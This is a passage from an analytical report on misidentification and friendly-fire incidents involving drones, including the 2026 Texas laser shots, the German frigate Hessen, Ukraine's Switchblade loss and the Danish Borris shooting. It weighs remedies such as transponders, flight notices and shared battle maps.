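| Airspace closure | Late on 10 February, lifted after about eight hours | 26 February, due to last until 24 June |

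Much of the confusion about dates comes from reports that give the date of an announcement or closure as the date of a shot. The Cipher Brief places the El Paso firing on 9 February. According to DroneXL, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace at 11.30 pm on 10 February. Duckworth (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, gives the same date for the closure. *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) gives 18 February, almost certainly in error, because the closure had ended a week earlier.

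The laser shot at Fort Hancock is best dated to Wednesday 25 February 2026. CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* places it on Wednesday and explains that it became public after the FAA closed the airspace late on Thursday. Shepardson also gives 25 February. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) says the military fired on Thursday 26 February, but a later version of the same agency story, the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), gives Thursday only as the day of the lawmakers' announcement. Muntean, Skores and Dautrich (2026), in *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*, considered the timing unclear, and the agencies do not appear to have published a date.

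Reports also differ on what CBP fired at near El Paso. The administration first announced that it had stopped a cartel drone incursion, and a congressional aide quoted in Arab News' *US military shoots down government drone in Texas accident, congressional aides say* (2026) spoke of four suspected cartel drones. DroneXL, relaying The New York Times, reports four Mylar balloons, which are made of shiny metal-coated film. The matching number suggests that the four suspected drones were the balloons. The Associated Press reported that the laser did not hit a target, which could mean that the beam missed or only that it hit no drone.

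### Who knew what before each shot

The FAA and the Pentagon were due to meet to review the laser's possible effects on air traffic. According to Muntean and colleagues, the Pentagon wanted to use the laser sooner, and CBP fired it before the meeting. The FAA then closed the airspace without first telling the White House.

The agencies still disagreed about whether this was allowed. A Pentagon nominee told senators that officials had coordinated for 14 months and did not need the FAA's approval. Duckworth replied that the law required the two agencies to assess the risk to the airspace together, and that the FAA said it had never received the data it needed. Both could be right if the Pentagon did not need approval and the agencies coordinated for months without completing the assessment.

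This dispute was about the laser's danger to passing aircraft. An FAA review might have delayed the shot, but CBP staff would not have learned from it that they were looking at balloons.

At Fort Hancock, troops lacked information that would have identified their target as a CBP drone. Citing an initial assessment, a Pentagon official told The Washington Post that CBP had not notified the military of the flight, so troops suspected a threat and fired (the Daily Herald carried the story as *US military used a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone*). The agencies' joint statement called the target "seemingly threatening" but did not assign blame. It is not publicly known what made the drone seem threatening, whether it carried a transponder, or whether the troops tried to contact CBP before firing.

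No learned classifier is known to have influenced either identification. Officials have not published the sensor recordings or described the software the crews used. A classifier with few categories might mislabel a balloon, but people can also mistake a distant, shiny object for a drone without software. DroneXL calls the El Paso mistake "a sensor calibration failure", but there is no public evidence for that either. For Fort Hancock, the missing notice is enough to explain why the troops did not recognise the drone, but not why they considered it hostile.

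### No published inspector-general findings on Texas

After a closed briefing on 4 March, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, said coordination "fell far below what should have happened", according to DefenseScoop's *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas after briefing* (2026). On 13 March, Duckworth asked the inspectors general of the transport, defence and homeland security departments to investigate both Texas shots together. Both senators' criticism is informed but political, and it does not replace an investigation. As of October 2026, no inspector general appears to have published findings on either shot.

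Before the incidents, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2026), dated 20 January, called for immediate attention to protecting American bases from drones. Unmanned Airspace reports that the inspectors blamed a lack of clear, standard policy. They found that approvals for counter-drone equipment differed so much between the services that bases struggled to deploy it. The advisory was mainly about missed threats, since it concerned bases that could not get defences.

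According to the Pentagon, the inspector general closed the advisory's first recommendation on 24 February, probably the day before the Fort Hancock shot. The timing shows that progress on defending bases can be poor evidence of coordination with other agencies that fly drones.

A separate review by the DoD Office of Inspector General comes closer to the Texas problem. *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026) explains that the office announced the review in April 2026 and changed its subject in June. The review will now look for gaps in how well counter-drone systems work together. The announcement contains no findings, does not mention Texas and was sent only to parts of the Pentagon.

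The military has kept using the laser. In DefenseScoop's *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year*, officials describe a test in New Mexico in March and an agreement with the FAA in April that the laser was safe to use in American airspace. In August, troops used it to shoot down three drones that they said cartels were operating. By September, they had shot down 11 in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. The identifications may be correct, but only the military has publicly vouched for them. The agreement about the laser's safety does not show that crews have become better at choosing targets.

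### A frigate asks its allies about a drone

On 27 February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two SM-2 missiles at an American MQ-9, a drone the size of a light aircraft, over the Red Sea. Both missed, and the drone continued its mission.

The Hessen had just arrived to protect merchant ships from the Houthis. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) cites a German military news site's report that the drone's transponder was off. The frigate's crew had asked nearby allies about the drone before firing. Those allies have not been publicly named, but their answers evidently did not identify it.

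Asking allies was the right step, but an ally who does not know about a flight can honestly say that it is not theirs. The Hessen belonged to a European Union operation, and other warships in the same sea were part of a separate American-led one. If the frigate's crew took such answers as proof that the drone was hostile, they made the same mistake as crews who treat a missing IFF reply as evidence of an enemy. No public account mentions a learned classifier in this case.

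### The Switchblade that turned back

Ukrainian troops shot down one of their own American-made Switchblade 600 attack drones after mistaking it for a Russian V2U. The Ukrainian news site Новини Донбасу (Donbas News) attributes this explanation to Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio and electronic-warfare specialist known as "Flash", who also published video of the incident.

According to Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian crew had launched the Switchblade at an important target, but Ukrainian jamming cut off their control. The drone returned to a reserve point and began circling near Ukrainian positions. A monitoring system then marked it as hostile, and an interceptor drone crew destroyed it.

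Two safety measures combined to make a friendly drone look like an enemy. The jamming was meant to stop Russian drones, and the return to a reserve point gave the operators somewhere to look for a lost drone. But to troops on the ground, a drone that arrives unexpectedly and circles overhead looks like one searching for a target. Even if the Switchblade's crew had announced its route, the announcement would have been wrong once the jamming took effect.

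This is the incident in this section in which a machine's label most clearly influenced the decision to attack. It is not known how the monitoring system produced that label. A learned classifier might have misidentified the drone's model, a programmed rule might have treated any unannounced drone as hostile, or a person might have entered the identity by hand. The account comes from one specialist, Beskrestnov, and there appears to be no official investigation to compare it with.

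Such losses are common in Ukraine, though nobody has published a reliable count. Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, which was summarising reporting by Business Insider. He thought the losses justified, saying it may be better to shoot down something that looks like a drone if it is flying at you from less than 100 metres away.

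Rozhkov's reasoning is sound for a cheap drone, since the drone can be replaced and a soldier who waits may die. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 100 metres in 3.6 seconds. The argument is weaker for the Switchblade, because the interceptor crew was protecting a wider area and destroyed an expensive weapon. Beskrestnov says that crews have destroyed friendly drones worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that commanders who demand immediate results add to the pressure.

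Soldiers can also disable friendly drones without shooting them down. UNIAN reports that some carry scissors to cut the optical cables that guide certain drones, and may cut a friendly drone's cable to be safe. In a panic, they may also jam every radio-controlled drone nearby, including their own.

### Forty-three shots at Borris

On the evening of 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers guarding Ukrainian trainees fired 43 shots into the sky over the Borris military range in western Denmark. They said they were firing at a drone. A Norwegian airliner passed over the range at about the same time.

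Danes were on edge because reports of drones had closed Copenhagen Airport six days earlier, and other airports and an air base had reported drones since. After a nine-month investigation, police could neither confirm nor rule out drones in the Copenhagen case, according to Reuters' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*. The armed forces concluded separately that drones had flown over military sites several times that month. A Danish minister warned in notes for a parliamentary hearing soon afterwards, Folketinget's *Talepapir* (2025), that people mistake small aircraft and wind-turbine lights for drones.

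In its official report, published in June 2026, the military placed the shots at 20.20, about ten minutes after the airliner had passed. The soldiers had described an object 150 to 200 metres up, but the airliner was at 2,800 metres. The chief of defence said that nobody had fired at a crewed aircraft.

sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) describes how journalists at the Danish broadcaster TV2 then found evidence that the shooting happened earlier. A resident had sent a message at 20.09 saying that soldiers had just shot at a plane over the camp. He and his wife recalled seeing flashing lights cross the range shortly before they heard the shots. Flight data showed a Widerøe Dash 8-400, a propeller airliner, over the camp between 20.06 and 20.07.

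On 1 October 2026, the head of the army, Peter Boysen, corrected the military's account, revising the time of the shots to between 20.06 and 20.08 (Lassen, 2026, *Forsvaret indrømmer*). B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026) describes this as an admission that soldiers fired while the airliner was overhead. In the more cautious wording quoted in Swissinfo's *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe*, the military cannot rule out that the shots coincided with the passage of a civil aircraft. The military still believes that the targets were probably drones, and the soldiers insist that they "under no circumstances" shot at an aircraft, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender fejl men afviser skud mod fly* (2026).

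The height estimate does not settle the matter, because it is very hard to judge the height of a light in a dark sky. An object passing overhead seems to move at a rate equal to its speed divided by its height. If the airliner was flying at 430 kilometres an hour, for example, it would have crossed the sky at the same apparent rate as this object at 175 metres:

430 × 175 / 2,800 ≈ 27 kilometres an hour

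That is an ordinary speed for a small drone. The airliner's wing lights, about 28 metres apart, would also have looked like lights just under two metres apart at the lower height. A soldier expecting a drone could therefore have watched the airliner and seen nothing to suggest otherwise.

This shows only that the mistake was possible. A drone could have been near the range at the same time, and the soldiers were closer than the villagers. But the supposed ten-minute gap was a strong reason to believe there were two objects, and the correction removes it. The soldiers may well have fired towards the airliner. The best evidence against this would be radar recordings that showed a second, lower object at 20.07. Police said in July that they had collected radar data.

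There is no sign that a learned classifier identified the object, and the published accounts are based on what soldiers saw. A camera with a laser rangefinder could have measured the distance and shown whether the object was a drone less than 200 metres away or an airliner 2.8 kilometres away. The Danish armed forces' June report (Forsvaret, 2026) describes plans for stronger counter-drone equipment, including software to support operational decisions. Such software would help at a place like Borris only if it showed civil air traffic to the soldiers holding the weapons.

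### Why small drones are harder to identify than aircraft

Crews misidentify jets and airliners too, but they usually have several ways to check an aircraft's identity, even if some fail. For small drones, they often have only one way or none. Both armies in Ukraine fly the same commercial models, and Beskrestnov says even different designs can look alike enough for crews to destroy their own drones.

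The number of objects in the air also makes identification harder. American officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, according to the Associated Press. That is about 150 a day, which crews must tell apart from birds, balloons and distant aircraft. Harmless objects are so common there that even a good classifier would produce many false alarms.

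The pilot of a jet that strays from its plan can usually explain why, but a jammed drone may lose its video, control link and satellite position at once, so neither the drone nor its operator can report where it has gone. The drone may then land, turn back, circle or carry on, depending on how its maker programmed it to act without a signal, and people on the ground see only what it does.

A small drone often comes into view only when it is close, so there is little time to respond. At 150 kilometres an hour, it covers 10 kilometres in four minutes, which is how much warning Tower 22 had. That is enough time to turn a camera and telephone a neighbouring unit. A soldier who first notices the drone at 500 metres has 12 seconds, enough to take cover or shoot. That choice depends on what the soldier already believes about drones in the area.

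### Transponders for drones

One remedy is to make friendly drones identify themselves. Beskrestnov expects losses like that of the Switchblade to become more frequent without reliable friend-or-foe equipment. A drone that replied correctly would have been safe from the crews in Texas and Ukraine, provided their systems could request identification and display the reply.

The Hessen case shows the simplest way for transponder identification to fail, which is for the transponder to be off. Operators have good reason to switch it off, because each transmission can reveal the drone to the enemy, as German pilots learned with Erstling. Jamming can also block the challenge or the reply, in which case the drones most likely to wander off course are also the most likely to go unidentified.

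An enemy could also copy an unencrypted identification reply onto an attack drone, and defenders might then mistake it for a friendly one. Encryption is less secure on small drones than on jets because armies constantly lose small drones, and an enemy may recover the equipment and its secret key from a wreck. Changing keys often limits the damage, but someone then has to load the right key into every drone and defending system.

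Transponders would therefore make the most sense on larger and more valuable drones, such as the Switchblade or a border patrol aircraft. For cheap quadcopters that may survive only a few flights, the cost and the work of managing keys could exceed the value of the drones saved.

### Flight notices and Delta

Telling others nearby about a flight takes almost no effort. According to UNIAN, Ukrainian operators sometimes message nearby units to agree on a time and direction for safe passage. A similar message from CBP would probably have prevented the Fort Hancock shot.

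The method fails when people forget, and a small failure rate matters when there are many flights. Suppose, as an invented example, that units in one area make 50 flights a day and announce each with a probability of 98 per cent. The chance that at least one flight goes unannounced on a given day is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

A crew that noticed every unannounced drone and assumed each was hostile would then misjudge a friendly one on most days. Notices also share the weaknesses of any flight plan. They may not reach the right people, which may have been the problem for the Hessen. An enemy can also exploit regular flights, as the attackers at Tower 22 may have done.

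Ukraine's Delta, an online battle-management system, replaces some of these messages with a shared map of Russian targets. The map also has a layer for tracking and managing Ukrainian drones, which UNIAN says can reduce friendly fire. A live position is better than a plan because it can show that a drone has turned back, as long as the drone or its operator can still report its position.

The map is least reliable when jamming cuts off those reports. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour moves more than 800 metres in 30 seconds, so a crew relying on a position that old might match the symbol to the wrong drone. They could then shoot down the friendly drone or let a nearby attacker pass. The crew also needs a working connection, and the drone's operators have to enter or share its data.

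As with any shared air picture, one unit's wrong label reaches every crew that uses the map. It is not known whether the system that mislabelled the Switchblade was part of Delta. An intruder could do more harm by marking an attacker as friendly or using the map to find Ukrainian drones and their crews. Restricting access reduces that risk but leaves more units without the map. There appears to be no published count of friendly drone losses before and after Delta added its drone layer, so the layer's effect is reasonable to expect but has not been measured.
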